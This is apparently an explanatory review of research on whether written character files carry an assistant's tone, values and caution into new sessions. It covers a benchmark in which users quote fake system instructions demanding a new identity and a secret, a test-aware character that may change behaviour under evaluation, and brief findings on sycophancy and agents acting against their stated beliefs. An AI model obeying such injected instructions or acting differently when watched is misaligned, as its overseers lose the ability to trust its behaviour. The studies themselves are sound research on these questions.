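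Choosing a cautious option is also easier for a model than carrying out a cautious procedure. Song and colleagues instructed Gemma 4 31B to adopt its least common behaviour on each of their 23 habits during everyday tasks. On average, the share of runs with the requested behaviour rose only from 3.6% to 23.0%. Use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but the requested way of handling missing information rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%, and in the smaller Gemma 4 12B it didn't rise. Asking for the models' rarest behaviours made the test hard, but the results still suggest that a score on choices between two options can overstate how well a model will follow an assigned disposition through a task.

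### Examples, observers and an optimiser

The native descriptions might have failed because they were badly written, or because a list of actual decisions would work better than prose. Babu and colleagues tried many alternatives on DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok 4.3. These three models had a lower average baseline (0.863) than the full set, and their ordinary 500-word descriptions came closer to breaking even.

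| Text given to the receiver | Transfer gain |
|---|---|
| The author's self-description, 500 words | −0.004 |
| The same text in the user's message instead of the system prompt | −0.005 |
| The same text, reworded by another model | −0.007 |
| The same text, with an order to answer as the entity described | −0.013 |
| The original or an optimiser's rewrite, whichever scored better in trials | −0.033 |
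| Another model's description, from 90 of the author's choices | −0.124 |
| The author's own description, from the same 90 choices | −0.116 |
| The author's own description, from choices on stable questions | −0.031 |
| A list of 30, 60 or 90 choices on other questions | −0.061, −0.087, −0.060 |
| A list of 30 such choices, with the options in random order | −0.043 |
| A list of 50 to 57 choices on stable questions, in random order | −0.008 |
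| A list of the author's answers to all 110 test questions | +0.097 |

Receivers given the list of answers to the test questions did very well, matching the author as closely as a fresh instance of the author did with the same list. The other two groups of models gained 0.046 and 0.062, with less room to improve. In all three groups, however, the receivers only had to look up each answer, as Ana's new session would if asked whom it works with.

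Examples from other questions better test whether a reader can work out a disposition and apply it. At first, these examples seemed to do serious harm, but this was partly due to their format. The chosen option always came first, so receivers picked up a position bias, which makes firm preferences look weaker than they are.

The examples were also poor. They came from the 90 candidate questions that had failed the screening for consistent answers. DeepSeek-V3 had no majority choice on 30 of them, and the researchers recorded the first option listed as its choice. So a receiver given this list was studying preferences that the author didn't have.

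The loss nearly vanished when Babu and colleagues randomised the order and used stable questions as the source. The gain was −0.008, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.024, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Even with 50 or more genuine decisions by the author, performance on new questions did not detectably improve. Babu and colleagues changed the order, the questions and the number of examples together, so their results can't show how much each flaw contributed to the loss.

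Descriptions written from a list of 90 of the author's choices did much worse than the author's free account of itself. This was true whether another model wrote the description or the author did, without knowing that the choices were its own. The gap therefore doesn't show that the author has inner knowledge that an observer lacks. The poor source questions seem to have caused much of the damage here too. With stable questions, a fresh instance of the author had a fidelity of 0.846 after reading the observer's description and 0.852 after reading the author's description from the same choices, compared with 0.904 for the author's free account.

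The most thorough attempt to improve the description used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an optimiser. It received the current description and a list of where the receiver's choices differed from the author's, and it rewrote the description over five rounds. In five of six combinations, none of the rewrites beat the original in the trials. In the sixth, one rewrite beat the original by 0.006 in the trials, but its gain on the real test was −0.104, compared with +0.065 for the original. The optimiser worked from the same unstable questions, so a better procedure might still find a description that works.

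### Why the native descriptions failed

One explanation is that the author can't state its own profile. The evidence on self-reports makes this plausible, and it fits the contrast with the assigned policies, where the author had the specification in its prompt and could repeat it without insight. But poor self-knowledge can't explain everything, because an author or observer with a record of real choices wrote no better description, and receivers that saw those choices directly showed no measurable gain on new questions either.

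The descriptions may also be too vague. An invented line such as "I value accuracy and clear communication" could support either a rounded figure in a headline or the exact one with its decimals. Each receiver would then choose by its own habits, which would explain why different authors' descriptions moved a given receiver in much the same way. But if vagueness were the only problem, a new instance of the author should choose as the author did, and reading the description should do it little harm. The fall to 0.918 suggests that the descriptions also pushed choices in wrong directions. In an exploratory breakdown of the main subjects, the largest loss was on questions about the model itself, where one might expect a self-description to be most useful.

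The receivers may also have had little room to improve. For native profiles, the average distance between the baseline and the repeatability ceiling was about 0.09. For assigned profiles, receivers started at about 0.68, which left roughly 0.30 if the same ceiling applies. The policies' gain of 0.198 covered about two thirds of that distance. A native description could not have produced a gain that large, but limited room can't explain a loss, and the list of answers shows that receivers could still improve.

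Results from the two models that differed most, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.3 (with a baseline of only 0.828), also don't support this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.065 from reading Grok's description, the largest gain of any combination, while Grok lost 0.057 from reading DeepSeek-V3's, the largest loss. The effect may depend on which model is reading, since DeepSeek-V3 was the receiver in every clearly positive result for a native profile, apart from the lists of answers to the test itself.

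The best explanation is probably a combination of vagueness and similarity. Assistants from different labs already share a broad outlook, so general statements about values mostly describe what the receiver has anyway. Models may differ on these questions through a collection of small preferences that don't follow from any principle a writer could state, whereas a guardian's choices follow from a principle someone wrote first. Babu and colleagues can't confirm this with their design, because their assigned profiles differed from the native ones both in origin and in distance from the receivers. They could separate the effects of these two differences by assigning a policy that changes the source model only slightly, so that receivers start at 0.89 there as well.

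### Limits of the experiment

The test used short English exchanges with a helpful assistant, and its single-letter answers could not show whether an author's tone had carried over. Babu and colleagues also excluded models whose choices depended too much on the order of the options, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the findings apply best to models with fairly stable preferences. Their intervals account for variation in the questions but not in the models or descriptions. Most conditions had only one description per author and length. When three of the models wrote new descriptions, the scores changed by 0.022 on average, more than the average loss at 500 words but much less than the gains from the assigned policies.

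They also tested only two kinds of author, one with a generic prompt and one with an explicit policy. Ana's old assistant belongs to neither group if it became wary over a month of conversation. It has no policy to copy, but it could consult a long record of corrections and decisions when it writes the file. That record might make its new disposition easier to describe than a native one, or the assistant might summarise the record as badly as those authors summarised their 90 choices.

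The models mostly worked without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers turned it off or minimized it where they could, to save time and money. GLM-4.5-Air was an exception, and in the main runs its hidden reasoning left no room for an answer in about 7% of calls. A session that reasons at length could reread a line about wariness and work out what it implies for the friend's email before working on the return. Babu and colleagues' results don't show whether that would make a native description useful.

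## Facts recalled, facts volunteered and values acted on

A session that has loaded a character file can give a stated fact when asked, combine the facts into an account of itself, or act on a stated value in a new case. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, call these abilities recall, composition and enactment.

A session can recall facts, volunteer them or act on its values without doing all three. Suppose Ana asks her new session whom it works with, and it answers correctly. Her accountant then joins the chat and asks the session to introduce itself. It says it is an AI assistant that can help with documents and email, but mentions neither the tax project nor its wariness. When the friend's email arrives with a figure for the deduction, the session looks up the deduction before changing the return. This session recalls facts and acts on its values but doesn't volunteer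 what it knows. Another session might introduce itself as Ana's wary tax assistant and then enter the friend's figure in the return without checking it.

Models sometimes act against what they have just correctly reported. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in a grid world, a simple simulated space that a model crosses one step at a time. gpt-oss-20b reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. Stated values also match decisions only loosely, in people as well as in models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.32 between the values that models declare on a questionnaire and those they express in decisions, compared with 0.41 for humans.

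A session can fail to act on its description at several points. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, distinguish anchoring, selecting, bounding and enacting. Anchoring means following the description instead of whatever the model associates with the character's name. Selecting means finding the part of the description that matters now, and bounding means staying within what the character could know. Enacting means only turning the selected knowledge into a natural reply. Selecting is probably the hardest of these for Ana's session when the friend's email arrives.

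### Sixteen invented agents

Zhao and Zhao built a benchmark, PAI-Bench, around sixteen invented agents. Each has a written identity that includes its name, its parent (an earlier agent it descends from), its mission, what it calls its collaborator, and its priorities in order. For example, CEDAR-ARCH-03 descends from PARENT-SPIRE and calls its collaborator ALLY-76.

The researchers gave each identity to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol. They put 32 questions or tasks to each combination of identity and model, which produced 1,536 replies. They started a new conversation for each one, and the program running the agent loaded the identity from a stored file, much as OpenClaw loads SOUL.md.

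When asked directly, all 48 combinations of agent and model correctly gave the agent's name, parent and form of address. Zhao and Zhao also asked for a four-sentence introduction that would naturally convey who the agent was, where it came from, its purpose and how it addressed its collaborator. The form of address appeared in 42 of the 48 introductions, the agent's name in 14, and the parent's name in 1. Of the 14 introductions that included the agent's name, 12 came from Sol and none from Luna. These counts come from a search for the exact names, so they don't depend on a judge model.

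### Why the names went missing

The wording of the request partly explains the omission. The request explicitly mentioned the form of address, but "where you come from" could refer to a developer or a project as easily as to a parent. It also included an instruction not to discuss internal codes, and PARENT-SPIRE looks like one.

To test this, Zhao and Zhao asked Luna for new introductions for eight of the identities. They replaced the loose phrases with the names of the fields, such as "direct identity parent", and kept the rest of the request, including the ban on codes. Seven of the eight new introductions included all three names, up from none before. Luna could evidently combine the facts once the request specified which ones to include.

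Luna, which had left out its own name, introduced itself as Enoch, or at least mentioned that name, in every introduction it wrote in response to the original request. Enoch was the software that ran the agent, and the text loaded at startup also described its predecessor and mission. In a separate follow-up, the researchers replaced the software's names with neutral labels such as BODY-IMPLEMENTATION and left the identity file and the request unchanged. Luna's name then appeared in 7 of 8 introductions, compared with 1 of 8 under the original labels. The parent's name still never appeared.

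| Appears in Luna's introduction (out of 8) | Original request | Fields named | Original startup labels | Neutral startup labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own name | 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Parent's name | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Form of address | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| All three | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Software's name (Enoch) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The columns for the original request and the original startup labels show essentially the same condition, run on different days. No count differs by more than one between them, so the large changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

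Something similar could happen with an ordinary character file. OpenClaw also puts its own text around SOUL.md, so a session asked who it is might describe the program instead of the character. If Ana's session doesn't mention its wariness when it introduces itself, she can't conclude much about whether it received the line. She could settle that with a direct question, and she would learn more from the friend's email than from either the introduction or the question.

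Some evidence also suggests that Luna wrote less faithfully about itself than about other things. Zhao and Zhao asked it for short paragraphs containing one to four facts, either about its own identity or about an unrelated project. A judge model gave the identity paragraphs an average score of 66.4% and the project paragraphs 90.6%. The gap was already 25 points when the paragraph needed only one fact, so combining facts doesn't seem to have caused it. But Luna had to speak as itself in the identity paragraphs and as a spokesperson in the project paragraphs, and that difference alone might explain the gap.

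### Decisions under opposed priorities

To test enactment, Zhao and Zhao paired the sixteen agents so that the priorities of the two agents in each pair called for opposite answers to the same question. In a typical case, an agent received four lawful and equally feasible plans, called North, East, South and West, that led to different outcomes. It had to choose a plan based on its highest priority that distinguished between them, and justify the choice in 80 to 120 words.

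A pair counts as correct only if both agents choose the plan that their own priorities favour. This partly makes up for the lack of a baseline, because a model that ignored the file and followed its own preferences would tend to choose the same plan for both agents and get the pair wrong. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) study models' own priorities in a related way in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, using a program to generate situations in which two values conflict.

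Each model faced 56 such paired cases. Sol got 53 right, Luna 44 and Terra 20. When a case has four plans, random guessing would get both agents right only one time in sixteen, so even Terra was probably using the file some of the time.

### False claims and authorised changes

Other questions tested whether an agent would give up its identity too easily. In one, the user quoted fake system instructions that told the agent to take the name TEMP-CROWN, accept a new parent and disclose a secret. The agent then had to write a short report that gave its real name and parent, protected the secret and recommended a plan.

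The benchmark's overall resistance scores are a poor guide to how the agents handled such claims. They average 55% for Luna, 58% for Terra and 68% for Sol, but three of the four questions behind them test whether the agent refuses to do something harmful, such as revealing a private token. All 144 replies to those three questions contained words of refusal, yet the judge gave 28 of them zero. Subtracting those questions leaves scores of about 66% for Luna, 59% for Terra and 77% for Sol on the fourth, which is about fake instructions.

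In a longer test, the agents faced ten distractions before making a decision, including a false ancestor and a request to play an agent with opposite values. The researchers helped the agents by writing replies into the conversation that labelled some of the distractions as temporary or unverified. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) covers harder cases, in which an agent that has promised to follow a rule must decide under time pressure or while someone argues that the rule doesn't apply.

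An agent's identity also has to change when someone with authority changes it. Zhao and Zhao sent some agents' new priorities in a system message, which the agent should accept, and others in a user message with the same "authorized" label, which the agent should ignore. Later, a user without authority asked the agent to undo an authorised update, and finally a system message restored the original order of priorities. After each authorised change, the benchmark's software rewrote the stored identity and new conversations loaded the new version, so the agents never had to decide what to write in their own files.

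A model could do well on these questions by obeying every system message and no user message. That policy would fail in OpenClaw, where the owner may legitimately ask for a change of character in an ordinary chat message.

### How far enactment lagged behind recall

The percentages below are grades by GPT-6 Astra, the main judge model, averaged over all sixteen agents.

| Result | Luna | Terra | Sol |
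|---|---|---|---|
| Names and forms of address given when asked | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Opposed pairs decided correctly | 44 of 56 | 20 of 56 | 53 of 56 |
| Recall | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| Applying values and mission | 61% | 56% | 82% |
| Accepting or rejecting changes | 76% | 57% | 81% |
| Rollback to the earlier identity | 79% | 75% | 87% |

Luna and Terra scored lower on enactment than on recall, while Sol's two scores were nearly equal. The table somewhat understates the gap because its recall score includes the introductions with the missing names, which lower it. For the eight fully synthetic agents (the other eight borrow motifs from the lives of dead public figures), the three models together averaged 88.0% on the direct questions and 64.2% on questions that required them to apply the agent's values or mission.

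None of the 32 questions asked an agent to state its order of priorities, so this is still not quite a comparison between knowing a value and acting on it. When Terra chose the wrong plan, it may have misread the order or failed to see which outcome served which priority. Asking the agent to state the order in a separate conversation would help distinguish these errors from a failure to act on what it knew.

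The size of the lag also depends on the judge. Zhao and Zhao had Claude Opus 5 grade the same 768 replies from the fully synthetic agents, and it gave them a mean score of 62.9%, compared with Astra's 75.4%. The two judges nearly agreed on the direct questions, which Claude scored at 86.7%, but Claude gave only 48.1% on applying values and mission. The lag was therefore 24 points with Astra as judge and 39 with Claude.

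Some of this difference comes from Astra's leniency. The instructions required a zero when a reply lacked a mandatory element. In 42 replies the required decision was missing or wrong, yet Astra gave credit to 28 of them and Claude to none. Giving a zero to those 42 replies and to another 56 that lacked a required name shrinks the difference between the judges to about 8 points. Claude may have been too strict in other cases. It gave zero to a reply that paraphrased the agent's mission accurately but didn't contain the official sentence. Both judges ranked Sol first and Terra last, but without human ratings we can't tell which judge measured the lag correctly.

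Each model answered each question only once per agent, so the results don't show how consistently an agent would make the same decision. All three models also come from one company, and the sixteen agents form only eight pairs.

### Traits that the task never mentions

PAI-Bench told the agents to choose by their priorities, but Ana's friend gives no such reminder. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models from eight makers would act on a profile without one. Each model received the profile of an invented person with hundreds of attributes, then an everyday errand whose outcome should depend on one or more of those attributes, though the errand didn't mention them.

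One of these invented people is a vegan. The model plays this person in four tasks. It fills in a questionnaire about dishes, discusses dinner with an assistant that keeps suggesting animal products, orders from a restaurant's website, and orders again in a desktop app. The word "vegan" doesn't appear in any of the tasks. Software checks the questionnaire and the orders, and a judge model reads the conversation about dinner.

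Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, passing 84.7% of 2,460 tasks. That is a large improvement on early 2025, when *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* reported that models often failed to act on a preference the user had stated within the previous ten turns. OpenAI's o1 acted on the preference half the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never did.

The GPT-5.6 versions passed 71.4% (Sol), 64.1% (Terra) and 56.2% (Luna). Terra did better than Luna, although it had done worse than Luna in PAI-Bench. On tasks about personal values, Terra passed 83.7%, slightly more than Sol. Terra's poor results on the opposed pairs may therefore be due more to those questions, perhaps to their ranked list of abstract priorities, than to a general inability to act on a description.

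Huang and colleagues also compared the four forms of the same errand. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 120 of 140 scenarios as questionnaires but failed 37 of those 120 in the desktop app. GPT-6 Astra failed 17 of the 119 it had passed as questionnaires. Some of these failures probably come from clumsy use of the screen, and some from chance, since repeated runs of two other models gave the same result on only 74% to 92% of tasks. Other failures clearly involve the character, as when Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 set up a device for someone sceptical of social media and operated the interface without trouble, but installed apps for photo sharing and public feeds.

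A file with many stances is harder to follow fully than a file with one, even if the stances don't interfere with each other. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1% of tasks that tested a single trait and 40.8% of those that tested several at once, usually three. If it held each of three unrelated traits 72.1% of the time, it would hold all three about 37% of the time, so the lower pass rate is no evidence of interference. By the same arithmetic, a session could follow each line of a dozen-line SOUL.md most of the time and still depart from the character somewhere in nearly every long task.

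Values and attitudes to risk carried over more reliably than tastes. The median model passed at least 73% of the tasks on each in all four forms. For sports, it passed 66.7% of questionnaires and only 34.4% of conversations. This may be partly because trained assistants already tend to be prudent and considerate but don't tend to favour any particular sport.

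## Tone, enthusiasm and caution under a character file

Suppose Ana wants her new session to be dry in tone, keen on the tax project and wary of unchecked claims. The session can show its tone in every sentence and its enthusiasm in most conversations, but it can show caution only when something doubtful or risky comes up and it notices. A file can therefore produce one of these traits and fail to produce another, and researchers have had to test them in different ways.

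### Tone and the advice beneath it

Tone can be observed in a transcript from the length, formality, humour and punctuation of the replies, and from how the assistant delivers bad news. A description can clearly change these. It is less clear whether an assistant with a new tone also gives different advice.

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built seventeen characters based on film, television, philosophy and music. The characters shared the same model, tools, memory settings and chat interface, and differed only in their written descriptions. All seventeen answered factual questions correctly, for example about the Great Wall of China, but their humour, framing and rhetorical flourishes varied sharply.

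The characters' answers did differ in content on one factual question. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the character described as an advanced physics student volunteered that the answer changes in floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way computers store decimals. The others addressed this only when a later question raised it, so the description had changed what the model mentioned unprompted but not the information it could draw on.

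Brennan and Cheong asked a sceptical character and a warm, earnest one how to give feedback on a friend's weak novel, and what to do about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. The two sounded very different, but 8 of the 14 pieces of advice that the researchers list came from both. Both characters recommended starting with the draft's strengths, giving specific notes, and talking to the coworker calmly and directly. They also suggested nearly the same words for that conversation.

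Four of the other six came only from the sceptic. For example, it distinguished a careless coworker from a malicious one and advised documenting the evidence before going to a manager. Brennan and Cheong suggest that the shared model supplies the core of the advice and the description shapes its periphery. But the periphery can matter a good deal, since someone who followed the sceptic's advice would start keeping records, unlike someone who followed the earnest character's.

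Brennan and Cheong asked each question only once, within one long conversation per character, and they call the observations illustrative. The same character might add or drop a few points if asked again, so we can't tell how many of the six differences the descriptions caused. A shared core also isn't necessarily a failure, because being earnest or sceptical doesn't require a particular view on whether to praise a draft before criticising it. If Ana asks for a drier voice and gets the same advice in a drier voice, the line has worked.

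Style instructions are probably most reliable when a session can follow them literally. In the Moltbook experiment, Oracle's character file ruled out questions, and Wilson and colleagues counted none in its posts and comments. They also counted none from GPT 5.4, whose default file had no such rule. If GPT 5.4 had received Oracle's file, the rule would have seemed to work even if the session had ignored it.

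An author can also convey a voice by pasting some of the old assistant's replies into the file. These samples show habits that the author hasn't noticed or can't name, but they also contain accidental features, such as the order of options that biased Babu and colleagues' receivers. A session that reads five short replies about tax might infer that its character is terse, when the replies were short because the questions were easy. A description at least lets the author specify which features matter.

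Another of Wilson and colleagues' agents, Mirror, had to imitate style from samples constantly, because its file instructed it to match the formality of whichever agent it was talking to and to reuse that agent's words. The researchers' measures don't compare Mirror's wording with its partners', so they can't show whether it followed these instructions.

### Enthusiasm and agreement

Enthusiasm can mean warm wording, but also effort, such as fuller explanations, follow-up questions and initiative. It can also become flattery, so a test of prompted warmth should check whether the session still disagrees when it ought to.

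Explainer and Mirror both had warm character files. Wilson and colleagues described Explainer as "warm, enthusiastic, a little nerdy" and instructed it to use examples liberally and check that readers had understood. Mirror was supposed to show warmth by making others feel understood. Explainer wrote nearly three times as many words per post as the control, while Mirror wrote slightly fewer than the control. Questions made up a smaller share of Explainer's sentences than of the control's, but because Explainer's posts were much longer, it probably asked about twice as many questions per post, assuming similar sentence lengths. That would fit the instruction to check for understanding.

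Explainer's enthusiasm didn't reduce its disagreement. It used 10.6 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, compared with 10.8 for the control. Mirror used 7.7, even though its file ruled out sycophancy. The instruction to reflect others may have caused that drop, but the drop isn't large, since four agents with the default character and altered operating rules scored even lower, from 4.8 to 7.0. Mirror also hedged at a third of the control's rate, despite a line in its file about holding its views lightly.

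Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether an agreeable character gives in more easily. They used twelve models, from the very small Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then received it again, preceded by a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether the model switched sides. They ran the test with ordinary system prompts and with descriptions of an agreeable character, built from trait words in three ways.

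They then used logistic regression to predict, from a model's scores, whether it had received the description. The regression gives each score a coefficient, β. If a score rises by one standard deviation, the odds that the model had the description change by a factor of e^β. A β of 0 means that the score does not help predict whether the model had the description.

For self-rated agreeableness on a personality questionnaire, β ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4, or a factor of roughly 37 to 81. For sycophancy, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, or a factor of 0.95 to 1.4. The highest sycophancy estimate was statistically significant, so at least one way of writing the description made the models somewhat more likely to give in.

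The contrast is probably less extreme than it looks from these numbers, because the model could take its questionnaire answers almost straight from the description. The two coefficients also aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire regression included five other traits while the behaviour regression used a single score.

People who want a friendly assistant may welcome the weak effect of character descriptions on sycophancy, since an agreeable person can be considerate without abandoning a moral judgement whenever someone objects. The earnest character in Brennan and Cheong's comparison was warm and still recommended honest feedback on the weak novel. Brennan and Cheong contrast descriptions with training a model to be warm, which other researchers have found can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

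A description can also produce a caricature. When Han and colleagues described a self-controlled character, the models' self-ratings rose for self-control and, by a wider margin, for conscientiousness, but fell for openness and agreeableness. A few trait words seem to have produced a generally stern character, at least in questionnaire answers.

Explainer's long posts also look exaggerated, but Wilson and colleagues invented that character, so there was no original to exaggerate. Ana is copying an existing assistant. If her old assistant was cheerful now and then and the new one is cheerful in every line, a judge model that scores replies for enthusiasm will give the new one the higher score. She would have to compare the new replies with the old ones and count both too much and too little enthusiasm as errors.

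### Caution in choices and in rules

A cautious session might look something up, ask, or choose an option it can reverse before it acts. Han and colleagues tested a narrow form of caution with the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists use to measure risk-taking in people. The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, given that good cards earn rewards and bad ones bring penalties. Turning over more cards is riskier.

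For this test, the researchers used the description of a self-controlled character, because people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. The models rated themselves as more self-controlled (β between about 2.2 and 2.9), but their card choices hardly changed. For those choices, a negative β would indicate greater caution. The values ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant.

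This is weak evidence about caution in particular. Self-control means managing impulses and pursuing goals, so a disciplined player might work out the odds and turn over many cards. The models are also old, and the researchers left out reasoning models.

Newer results are mixed. In a 2026 experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, character descriptions didn't bring models' behaviour into line with their questionnaire answers. But models did act on Babu and colleagues' guardian policy, and they mostly acted on the attitudes to risk in Huang and colleagues' profiles. Both texts gave the model much more information than a handful of trait words.

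An author can also try to produce caution through operating rules. Wilson and colleagues ran four agents with the default SOUL.md and different additions to AGENTS.md. Sentinel and Ghost had cautious rules. They were to stay out of a discussion when uncertain, avoid strong opinions, think carefully before joining a new community, and keep replies short. Before posting, they were to ask whether the post was necessary, accurate and safe. Maverick and Drifter were allowed to post, take positions and join communities as they saw fit. One agent in each pair kept its memory between sessions.

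| Agent | Rules | Memory | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Cautious | Yes | 84.5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Cautious | No | 93.2 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Maverick | Free | Yes | 89.0 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Free | No | 66.2 | 5.8 | 5 |

The cautious rules had no consistent effect on these measures. On average, the two cautious agents disagreed about as often as the two free ones, wrote longer posts, and took part in slightly more communities. Ghost had instructions to be brief and selective, but it wrote the longest posts of the four and took part in more communities than any of the other twelve agents.

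Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost took part in so many communities because, without a memory, it couldn't become attached to particular ones. But Drifter had no memory either, and it took part in only five communities. With one agent per condition, the difference may also be due to chance.

Conflicting instructions are another likely reason. All thirteen agents shared a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md, whose steps for every session included finding three interesting posts and commenting. An agent can't follow that checklist and also stay out of discussions whenever it is uncertain. Its caution could still show in what it declined to post, but the researchers measured the length, wording and location of what the agents did post. Ana's line about wariness could similarly conflict with an instruction to finish the return by Friday.

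Some anecdotal evidence suggests that wariness in a character's description can appear in a new situation. Many of Brennan and Cheong's characters noticed that someone was testing them, but the sceptic was the most vocal. It complained of a "lightning round" of scenarios and asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. This was in character, since its description portrayed someone who uses humour to resist exploitation. It also makes caution harder to test, because a session with a wary character may be more likely to recognise the test and change its behaviour in response.

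### Conduct when nobody sets a task

An agent's disposition should have more influence on what it does when it has no task. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put thirteen agents on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each for thirty hours with no goal. The agents were ordinary coding assistants running on Claude Opus 4.7. The program reset the session and the island every hour, but the agents' text files survived, including a SOUL.md that described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of learning.

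The agents climbed hills, built towers, drew patterns with the cubes, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. The researchers then ran five more agents without SOUL.md or most of the accompanying system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

Removing both texts at once didn't change the range of activities, so neither text seems necessary for it. But the comparison was coarse. A language model recorded which activities from a fixed list appeared in the agents' memory files, so the comparison could have missed changes in how long or how eagerly an agent pursued each one. It also didn't cover how the agents spoke. SOUL.md encouraged strong opinions, wit and occasional swearing, and those may well have disappeared when the file was removed.

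Claude Opus 4.7 was evidently exploratory already, so a line about curiosity had little to add. The same file didn't make other models explore as widely. Cloos and colleagues gave it to five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, and their activities were much narrower. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, for example. This could mean that curiosity comes from the model and the file can't supply it. But the researchers didn't run either model without the file, so it may have raised both from an even lower level. (Each model also ran in a different coding program, which may account for part of the gap.)

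The agents' notes had much clearer effects than their character file. One agent had learned that a hard throw of the rock produces extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from its memory files and asked it to build as many five-block towers as possible, its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on three other tasks didn't change significantly.

A false note may also have made one agent seem cautious. The agent recorded that jumping was useless for climbing and advised itself not to waste time trying. In thirty hours it never got onto a raised platform, although the other agents did so by jumping. The researchers didn't test whether deleting the note would make the agent start climbing. But when they deleted another agent's false belief that it could stack blocks reliably only by throwing them, its towers became taller.

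This suggests that Ana could convey some of the wariness by stating facts. A note that the friend's last two tax tips were wrong would give the session a specific reason to check the next one. The note wouldn't help with a doubtful claim from anyone else.

### Trait words and instructions to act

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested whether a described character behaves the same way when the setting changes. They built three text games with the same structure but different stories, in which the agent investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. In each game, the agent can read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around, and must solve four problems in order. Three models played the games with ten personality descriptions of about 80 words each, totaling 1,890 sessions.

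The story influenced the agents' behaviour more than the description did. It accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how much they read, talked and tested. GPT-4o spent 58% of its actions reading in the computer game and 24% in the disease game, while talking rose from 6% to 29%. The difference doesn't seem to come from the names of the actions, because GPT-4o talked even more in the disease game when the researchers replaced words such as "read" and "talk" with codes.

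The descriptions still made a large difference within each game. In the computer game, they explained, averaged across the measures, up to 64% of the variation in behaviour. In the disease game, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the description.

Wang and colleagues used a consistency index to find out which characters stayed recognisable from one game to the next. They first averaged each character's scores on 16 measures of behaviour in each game, such as the share of actions spent talking. For each measure, they subtracted the average over all ten characters in that game and divided by the standard deviation. This removes the effect of the story and leaves a profile of how the character differs from the others. They then correlated the character's profiles for each pair of games and averaged the three correlations. The index is 1 if a character stands out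 in exactly the same way in every game. When the researchers shuffled the characters' labels at random, the index stayed below 0.33 in 95% of cases.

One of the ten descriptions closely resembles Ana's line. It describes someone who wants evidence from several kinds of source before deciding. Its index was 0.03 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with GPT-OSS-120B, so neither result is distinguishable from chance. But none of the 16 measures recorded whether the agent compared its sources, so the agent may have been wary in a way the index missed.

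The character with the highest average index was a sociable one, whose description began, "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". Wang and colleagues thought it transferred well because these words refer to an action, talking, that was available in every game. To test this, they rewrote the description to begin, "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and had GPT-4o play with both versions.

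| Pair of games | Correlation, original wording | Correlation, abstract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and computer | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Disease and theft | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Computer and theft | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average (consistency index) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 95% drop in consistency, but consistency was already low with the original wording. Its score of 0.22 is below their own threshold for chance, and nearly all of it comes from one pair of games. The amount of talking is a clearer measure. The agent talked more than the average character in all three games under both wordings, but by 0.31 to 0.88 standard deviations with the original wording and only 0.12 to 0.34 with the abstract one.

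The rewrite also replaces plain words with academic jargon, which makes it much harder to understand than the original. Its weaker effect may therefore be due to obscurity as well as abstraction. A plain abstract line such as "You value other people's views" would have been a better comparison.

A second rewrite, of a character who likes to examine every source once, lowered the index from 0.86 to 0.37. That result is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere reports an index of about 0 for the same character and model. The number of action words alone doesn't predict consistency. A description of a quick, intuitive learner contained none of the action words on the researchers' list but was among the most consistent. The description about examining every source contained four and ranked near the bottom, perhaps because its words applied equally to every action.

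Wang and colleagues also explicitly directed GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on reading, talking or testing. The share of the required action rose in eight of the nine combinations of directive and game, often substantially. But the story still influenced how far the agent complied, and the share varied between games by 17 to 27 percentage points.

The directive to run tests had no effect in the theft game. Wang and colleagues argue that the story had already raised testing to its maximum. But tests made up less than a fifth of the agent's actions, well below the required 60%. The agent could use each source only once per stage, so it may have run out of things to test.

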